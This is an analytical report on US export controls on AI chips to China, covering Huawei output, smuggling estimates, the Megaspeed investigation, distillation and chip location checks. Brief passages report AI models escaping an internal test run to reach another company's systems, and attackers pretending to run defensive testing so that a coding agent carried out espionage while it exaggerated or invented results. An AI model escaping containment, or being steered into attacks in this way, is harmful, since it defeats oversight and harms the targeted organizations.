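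For now, memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch expects only 240,000 to use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest need stockpiled or smuggled HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had identified HBM as the bottleneck a year earlier.

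DeepSeek's plans show how scarce the better chips are. The Chinese model developer intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory, at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The finished cluster would have about as much computing power as the Horinger site has now.

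CXMT should ease the memory shortage. Epoch's model has it devoting 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would then fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia is also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte, 2.7 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and about 9 times in 2028. Multiplying the two factors gives Nvidia's total advantage over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

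- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

So a twentyfold expansion of memory production would bring Huawei to only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

The gap is smaller for running finished models, which depends more on memory speed. Measured by total memory speed, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it already matches Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, although distant chips in it share congested links. Huawei's software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run.

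Chinese analysts describe the limits in similar terms. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times report, cites one who names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and another who says Chinese chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking layers of circuits. China can still import most of the machines for bonding the layers because US controls do not cover them. But Huawei does not plan to stack its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do so.

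Much of this weakness does come from the controls. Huawei built the 910C with TSMC's dies and South Korean memory, some of which it got by evading the rules, and would presumably have kept buying both if it could. Chinese companies would also have bought more from Nvidia. Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that if no American AI chips reached China in 2026, legally or otherwise, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China that year. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the United States would gain less than 4 times as much. These ratios cover only one year's new chips, so they change much more than the ratio between the two countries' total stocks.

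### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares two paths for American policy. The comparison uses the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales. The American advantage rises from 6 to 12 times in 2027. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big US cloud companies, and the advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027. After that, much depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

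| US policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |

Most of the early gain from strict enforcement would have to come from cutting off smuggled and rented chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales, less than 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Enforcement cannot recover chips already smuggled in, but a country that cannot keep adding chips soon falls behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

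Rhodium's scenarios pair each policy with both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip output, instead of making that growth depend on the policy. They therefore do not test Jensen Huang's objection that strict controls would speed up China's own chip industry.

In the four results, if American policy has no effect on Chinese output, strict enforcement raises the 2030 advantage from 5 to 17 times if that output grows slowly, or from 3 to 5 if it grows fast. If Huang is completely right, strict enforcement causes fast growth and a transactional policy would have kept it slow. The 2030 advantage is then 5 times under either policy, and strict enforcement's only gain is a larger lead in the years before. On these numbers, the backlash could at most cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030. If the controls only make fast growth somewhat more likely, they still produce a larger advantage on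 average than a transactional policy.

This comparison may be too favorable to the controls. Chinese output could grow even faster than in Rhodium's fast case, and the ratio leaves out both the sales that American firms would lose and the stronger Chinese industry after 2030. But the fast case already looks optimistic for China compared with Epoch's forecast. Even if China increased the wafers it devotes to HBM eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2028. Other Chinese designers would add to the total, but Nvidia's output will probably also grow between 2028 and 2030.

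Rhodium expects a muddled middle course between the two policies, with Beijing pursuing self-reliance throughout. If Beijing would do that whatever Washington decides, Huang's objection is much weaker.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the same firm, rates a group of countries built around the G7 as "dominant" in semiconductors but "at parity" with China in AI models.

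*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar figure for Chinese models from a Mozilla study. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The latest models from OpenAI and Google had 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

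Such comparisons depend heavily on the tests used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once most models do well on a test, even a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in scores.

Harder tests of hacking ability showed a wider gap in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the results. In one test, the models had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model, but it never achieved the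 most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The most capable closed models achieved that for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a simulated company network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one attempt in ten. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed six or seven attempts in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark. Still, the difference between none and 20 is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that a model can be close to the frontier on a general index while failing completely at some of the hardest tasks. K3.1 Pro may since have closed part of that gap.

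### Why a large gap in compute costs China so little time

If the quality of a country's models depended only on its compute, China would be much further behind. The delay would be the time the follower needs to grow to the leader's present size:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a sevenfold gap corresponds to a lag of ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 2.1 years. The measured lag is about a quarter of a year.

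Better training methods account for some of the difference. Suppose that each year new methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Effective compute then grows fivefold a year (2.5 × 2), and the lag shrinks to ln 7 ÷ ln 5, or 1.2 years. This assumes that Chinese labs get the new methods as soon as American labs do. They learn many of them from published research and some from distillation, and a follower can skip part of the leader's trial and error because it already knows what is possible. The shortage of chips also gives Chinese labs a strong incentive to get more out of each one. American labs can copy the methods that result, though, so these methods help Chinese labs most when American labs are slow to adopt them.

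National totals also exaggerate the gap between labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but it has to share them between research and hundreds of millions of users. ChinaTalk's estimate includes a dedicated training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese developers. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, that cluster would take about three weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. China can therefore still train a large model, but its shortage limits how many labs can do so at once and how many experiments each can run beforehand.

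Chinese labs have also kept using the hardware that the controls were supposed to deny them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that more than 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Because so many smuggled and rented chips are still in use, the three-month lag is poor evidence of how Chinese labs would do under controls that worked. By the formula above, widening the compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold would add ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 years to the lag, or about nine months, and about five months if methods also improve as supposed. Both figures are probably too high, since the formula overstates the present lag, but even a few extra months would be a large increase on three. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst whom Tao quotes, expects the gap to last "for quite some time" because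 large training clusters cost so much.

### Serving users, and models the public cannot use

The shortage of compute matters more once a model has many users. A developer trains a model once but needs computing power for every answer, and an AI agent that works for hours needs a lot of it. In ChinaTalk's estimate, serving users accounts for more than three-quarters of the minimum computing power Chinese developers need. The newest chips are also particularly good at serving users. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents, which measure only arithmetic, may therefore understate what China loses by using older chips.

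Income is a rough measure of the restrictions' effect. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips is not the only reason for this gap. Chinese firms also charge less, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Open weights also let Moonshot's models spread without Chinese chips, because companies in Europe or America can download them and run them on their own Nvidia hardware.

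The measured lag also covers only publicly available models, and American labs work with stronger models before they release them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from an internal test run with reduced safeguards and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's poor containment more than the models, but the incident showed how capable the models already were. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, but it moves quickly from launch to publication and promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks. The American lead inside the labs is therefore probably longer than 93 days, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

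### What is known about military use

The public evidence about what China's armed forces do with advanced AI is thin. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and other sources to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities. Some Chinese universities do a good deal of defense research, so this is a plausible route to the military, but a university's purchase does not prove that the armed forces used the chips.

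In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. The chatbot had 13 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A project that small needs few chips, so export controls on the most powerful ones would hardly have slowed it.

A better-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Only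 a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the hackers had to check the model's work because it exaggerated or invented results. Chip controls could not have stopped the campaign, because the hackers were using an American company's model.

A lead in models also turns into a military advantage most directly in cyber operations. The July tests suggest that American models could write browser attacks that Kimi K3 could not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company for about £65, so an attacker with plenty of compute can try repeatedly. A defender with the better model can find the same flaws first, but benefits only if someone fixes them before rivals catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can repair them. Most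 of the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited old problems, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a lead in AI does not fix.

Other uses depend less on computing power. A drone that recognizes vehicles can use a small model on a modest chip, and a military planning system depends at least as much on good data and trained staff as on the latest language model. Armed forces often take years to adopt new software, so an army that adopts it quickly could get more from a three-month-old model than a slower rival gets from the newest one.

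That would change if AI systems began to build their own successors without human help, which Rhodium calls full recursive self-improvement and thinks may be near. More compute would then mean more AI systems doing research, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. For Anthropic and others who expect self-improvement soon, a delay may be enough. They also argue that the United States can slow its development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Huang regards self-improvement as another step in normal AI development, which would make a delay of some months worth much less.

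## How restricted chips and model capabilities still reach China

Chinese developers can get restricted American technology without a license in several ways. Smugglers buy chips in a third country and ship them to China, which breaks US law. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Developers can also train their own models on answers from American models, which requires an account but no restricted hardware.

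### Diversion through third countries

Grunewald notes that in most known smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more AI chips than it had a clear use for. The chips then moved to China, often through brokers. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so dealers there can look for customers fairly openly. In the summer of 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100.

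In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a US server maker, with smuggling the company's AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers, and the indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The servers OBON reportedly received would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Officials can see such mismatches in shipping records, but they usually have to visit a site to learn whether the servers are there.

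Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute at the time and 3 percent of the world's.

The first calculation starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers import without a dealer, for a total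 of 700,000.

The first calculation depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The second uses dealer figures from a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk also used that study to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimates are therefore not independent, and an error in the dealer figures would affect them all.

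*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a newer and larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. But a recent chip needs closer to two kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, which would make the total about 750,000. In computing power, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are all H100s, or 1.7 million if they are all newer B200s. The estimate also covers most of 2026, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's.

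SemiAnalysis has long found that factories ship more AI chips than it can locate in data centers outside China. Any data center the firm overlooks inflates this gap, and much of the underlying data is private. But the firm supports its case with public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Taiwan lists a server's first destination while China lists where it was made, so a server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures.

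Some of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export, but their prices suggest that many are not. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, about what a server with eight top Nvidia chips costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 eight-chip servers, or 220,000 chips. Some may be legal imports, but Grunewald thinks roughly 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under license, which would fill only 5,000 servers.

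Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar discrepancy in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials, who may cooperate with Washington, but much less reason to hide them from Chinese officials.

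The risk of smuggling raises the price of chips. Smuggled chips cost about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese company that buys them gets a third to a half fewer chips for its money.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents chips avoids this premium. It sends its data and programs to a foreign data center and receives a trained model or answers, while the chips stay abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, but this figure does not separate the two. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude rentals.

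Chinese companies can also lose access to rented chips, whereas they can keep using smuggled ones whatever Washington does next. The data center is in another country, under another government's laws, and the owner can end the contract. After BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, data center operators with Chinese tenants reportedly began trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks put loans for related projects on hold.

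Customs officials see only a legal shipment to a country such as Malaysia. The data center's owner knows who pays the bills, but that customer may be a subsidiary or an agent for someone else. Chinese companies can also build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues describe as legal. Because the chips never leave the country, export license requirements do not apply to them.

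Sometimes the rented chips are in China. According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI developers and the maker of the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Neither company has an evident connection to AI. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia within about two years. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

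This business was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Grunewald gives reasons to doubt that Megaspeed was really independent. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China.

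US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. In late 2025 Nvidia checked Megaspeed's equipment at the government's request and found about 86,000 chips, which left 50,000 missing. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published the number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Among the large items in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, this one has the weakest evidence, because the missing chips may have been in storage.

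A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official account of the investigation. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

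*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report on the investigation. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official responsible for export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler instructed the agents to follow the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

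The joint statement calls some of the press coverage inaccurate but doesn't specify the errors, give a date for the transfer, or mention any step in the investigation after June 2025. The two accounts agree that Justice took over but leave unclear whether Nvidia's intervention was the reason. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the critical account comes from unnamed officials and that no charges were public by December 1.

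Commerce also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it listed, according to press reports cited by Rhodium Group. It listed the company on November 23, 2026, after Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had drawn public attention to the case. US officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence.

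BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them even ordinary parts, and applications face a presumption of denial. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* reports that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS justified the listings by a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had taken place.

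BIS could therefore have listed Megaspeed without first proving that it had smuggled anything. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to wait to avoid disturbing a criminal case, but Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the visit in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. Nvidia's refusal to sell limited the damage in the meantime, though it did not bind other suppliers of servers and parts.

### Distillation

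In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. Answers that include the steps of a solution are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Distillation does not replace chips, because the developer still needs a lot of computing power to build a capable model first. It mostly saves the developer the work of figuring out how to make a model good at reasoning, coding or acting as an agent.

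Distillation is cheap compared with buying chips. Suppose an American company charges $25 for a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A million answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, about a quarter the price of one of the servers in SemiAnalysis's trade data. The developer also has to pay for training, and may lose its accounts if the American company notices.

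On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations. The government depends largely on the companies that run the models for evidence, because only they can see the questions users send. Those companies also compete with the developers they accuse.

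Beijing has publicly called the accusations baseless and American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). AI developers everywhere use it, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

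People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and money. She compared distillation to teaching students to pass a test, which can raise their scores more than their understanding.

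The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 fit her comparison fairly well, since the model did much worse at hacking than its general benchmark scores would suggest. But a shortage of computing power could have produced the same pattern, so the tests cannot show how much distillation contributed. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly above the latest OpenAI and Google models on one index, which is also hard to reconcile with the official's view. A developer that had mainly copied its rivals would more likely have stayed behind them, unless it learned mainly from Anthropic's models, which still scored higher.

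Distillation requires collecting a model's answers, so Chinese developers cannot distill models that American companies keep for internal use. This limits how much distillation can reduce the American lead.

### Whether leakage means the controls have failed

Critics of the controls can argue that if a third of China's AI compute arrived illegally, the controls clearly did not keep restricted chips out. Supporters can answer that the prices show a shortage. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as they liked, competition among dealers would push the price down to Nvidia's price plus transport. Chinese buyers instead pay 50% more, or even double.

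This premium reduces the computing power a company can buy. If a leading developer's computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a rival that gets a third to a half fewer chips for the same money loses the equivalent of five to nine months' growth. The amount smuggled also suggests that the controls limit supply. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as one American company, xAI.

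Even with the black-market premium, smuggled chips can be better value than legal ones. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Over the next three months, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of better chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips provided about 3.6 times as much processing power per dollar as the H20s. The H20 was still better value for running finished models, because of its fast memory.

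The same episode suggests that many buyers turn to smuggled chips only when they cannot buy legally. After Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, black-market demand appeared to fall, though it may have recovered once Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. The controls thus created some of the smuggling that critics cite against them. Smuggling did not replace all the lost sales, however, because buyers who could not find or afford smuggled chips went without.

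The effect of the controls also differs by channel. Smuggling is expensive and limited enough that the controls on shipping chips to China work somewhat like a heavy tax. Before November 2026, they did much less to stop a company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. They hardly limit distillation, except that a developer needs chips to train on another model's answers. The case for the controls is therefore strongest for smuggling, the channel officials have worked hardest to close, but even smuggling may have been growing. SemiAnalysis's figure of $11 billion for 2026 is well above the $3 billion that Juniewicz found for Malaysia in the two previous years, although the two figures cover different routes.

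### Enforcement and location checks

The Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. It had also raised penalties for export violations to record levels. But reporters had counted dozens of chip dealers in China in 2024 alone. These dealers break no Chinese law, and American officials can rarely reach them. The officials therefore have to stop the chips before they get to China, in countries where they need the local government's help.

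BIS also relies on the companies it regulates. In late 2025, Nvidia, not BIS, counted Megaspeed's chips, although it had sold many of them and had an interest in finding them all. More generally, Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume someone can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent access through the cloud, but provide no means of doing so.

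The November 2026 rule requires licenses for most shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion, so some of the checking happens before export. Nvidia has since asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop supplying the four in Southeast Asia, according to a press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. The rule could sharply reduce diversion there, but it also gives BIS more applications to examine, and smugglers may move to countries it doesn't cover.

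Location checks would let officials keep track of a chip after it has shipped. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed to require them for advanced chips. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

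distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there takes at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A chip across the strait in Johor can answer in one or two. A reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometers of the server and therefore not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, unless he extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in another device near the server.

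The check is less precise near the Chinese border, where chips on either side could reply equally fast. A congested network may also slow a reply, so officials would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to inspect, not as proof of smuggling. If a smuggler kept a chip offline, the missing reply would give officials a reason to ask the registered owner where it is. Such a system might have shown within days whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were in Southeast Asian warehouses, provided they were plugged in.

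Location checks cannot detect chip rental, because the chip is where its owner says it is. To detect rental, the data center has to identify its customers and who controls them. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term but notes that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others. Providers already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognize AI training from power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

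A more ambitious proposal would build a meter into each chip to count its calculations. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this, and another 4 years to put it into enough chips to matter. If they had started in the spring of 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, and the chips already in China would still lack them.

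## When other countries' suppliers replace the restricted ones

A country under export controls can also legally buy what it needs from companies whose governments do not restrict the sale. Suppose Chinese chipmakers buy 100 machines of some type each year, 40 from American firms and 60 from Japanese ones. If the US government bans the American sales and the Japanese firms sell China 30 more machines, China gets 90 machines, only 10 fewer than before, while American firms have lost 40 sales.

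If foreign suppliers replace a share r of the lost sales, the price of denial is:

lost sales per machine denied = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

In the example, r is three-quarters, so American firms lose four sales for every machine China goes without. If r were nine-tenths, they would lose ten sales for each one. If nobody else makes the machine, r is zero and each lost sale denies China one machine.

The share of restricted sales that foreign suppliers replace depends on whether they make a comparable product, can increase production, and have their government's permission to sell. For the best AI chips, the share is close to zero, because Nvidia has no foreign rival of the same quality and the foreign direct product rule stops TSMC from making such chips for Chinese customers. Replacement is more likely for chipmaking equipment, because Dutch and Japanese firms are among the world's largest suppliers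 and are subject to their own governments' export rules.

The US government has worried about other countries' suppliers replacing American ones even when the restriction was China's. In 2023, China barred operators of Chinese infrastructure from using memory chips made by the American firm Micron. The United States then urged South Korea to dissuade Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's sales, according to a 2023 brief from the think tank CEPA.

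### What the trade data show

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's research service, measures how trade changed after the American controls. It covers monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 by the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan under 32 customs codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and related parts, and 2 for wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips.

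The study covers four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023, but not additions to the Entity List. The first two rounds affected only chips. The last two, in October 2022 and November 2023, also affected five of the equipment codes.

Chinese demand was changing anyway, so simply comparing exports before and after a rule would be misleading. The economists instead used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the affected trade with the change in similar trade that the rule did not cover. Suppose European exports of a restricted type of machine to China double, while exports of unrestricted types to China grow by 25 percent. In the rest of the world, both grow by 10 percent. Exports of the restricted type to China have then grown by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 relative to the unrestricted types, and an economist using this method would attribute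 that 60 percent increase to the American rule.

On this measure, American chip exports to China fell by 21.6 percent. American equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other six economies rose by 66.2 percent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year, but the results varied widely between them:

| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
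| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| United States | No clear change | −22% |

Taiwan's exports fell in both categories. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties to the American chip industry, which make its firms especially likely to follow American rules. So for chips, the controls also affected exporters outside the United States. Chip exports from the six economies together showed no significant change on average, but they rose about 16 percent in the first month and were down about 36 percent by the tenth.

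The equipment result is statistically much firmer than the one for American chips. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval running from an increase of roughly 38 percent to one of 100 percent, while the interval for American chips runs from a fall of 39 percent to no change. The bigger worry about the equipment result is that China was subsidizing new chip factories at the time, which could have raised demand for the machines that Washington had restricted. When the economists also allowed for changes in Chinese demand within each broader customs heading, the increase shrank from 66 to about 37 percent but was still highly significant.

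Customs codes are also too broad to separate the products that American rules restrict from those they don't. A single code covers nearly all chipmaking machines, and an Nvidia H100 can share a code with the controller in a washing machine. The 21.6 percent fall is therefore a poor measure of how many AI chips China lost. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4 percent would have reduced American chip exports by as much. That may be a fair comparison for the whole industry, but developers who wanted H100s faced restrictions much closer to a ban.

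### Replacement or stockpiling

A rise in European and Japanese sales to China does not prove that those sales replaced American ones. Chinese chipmakers may have bought machines early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports next.

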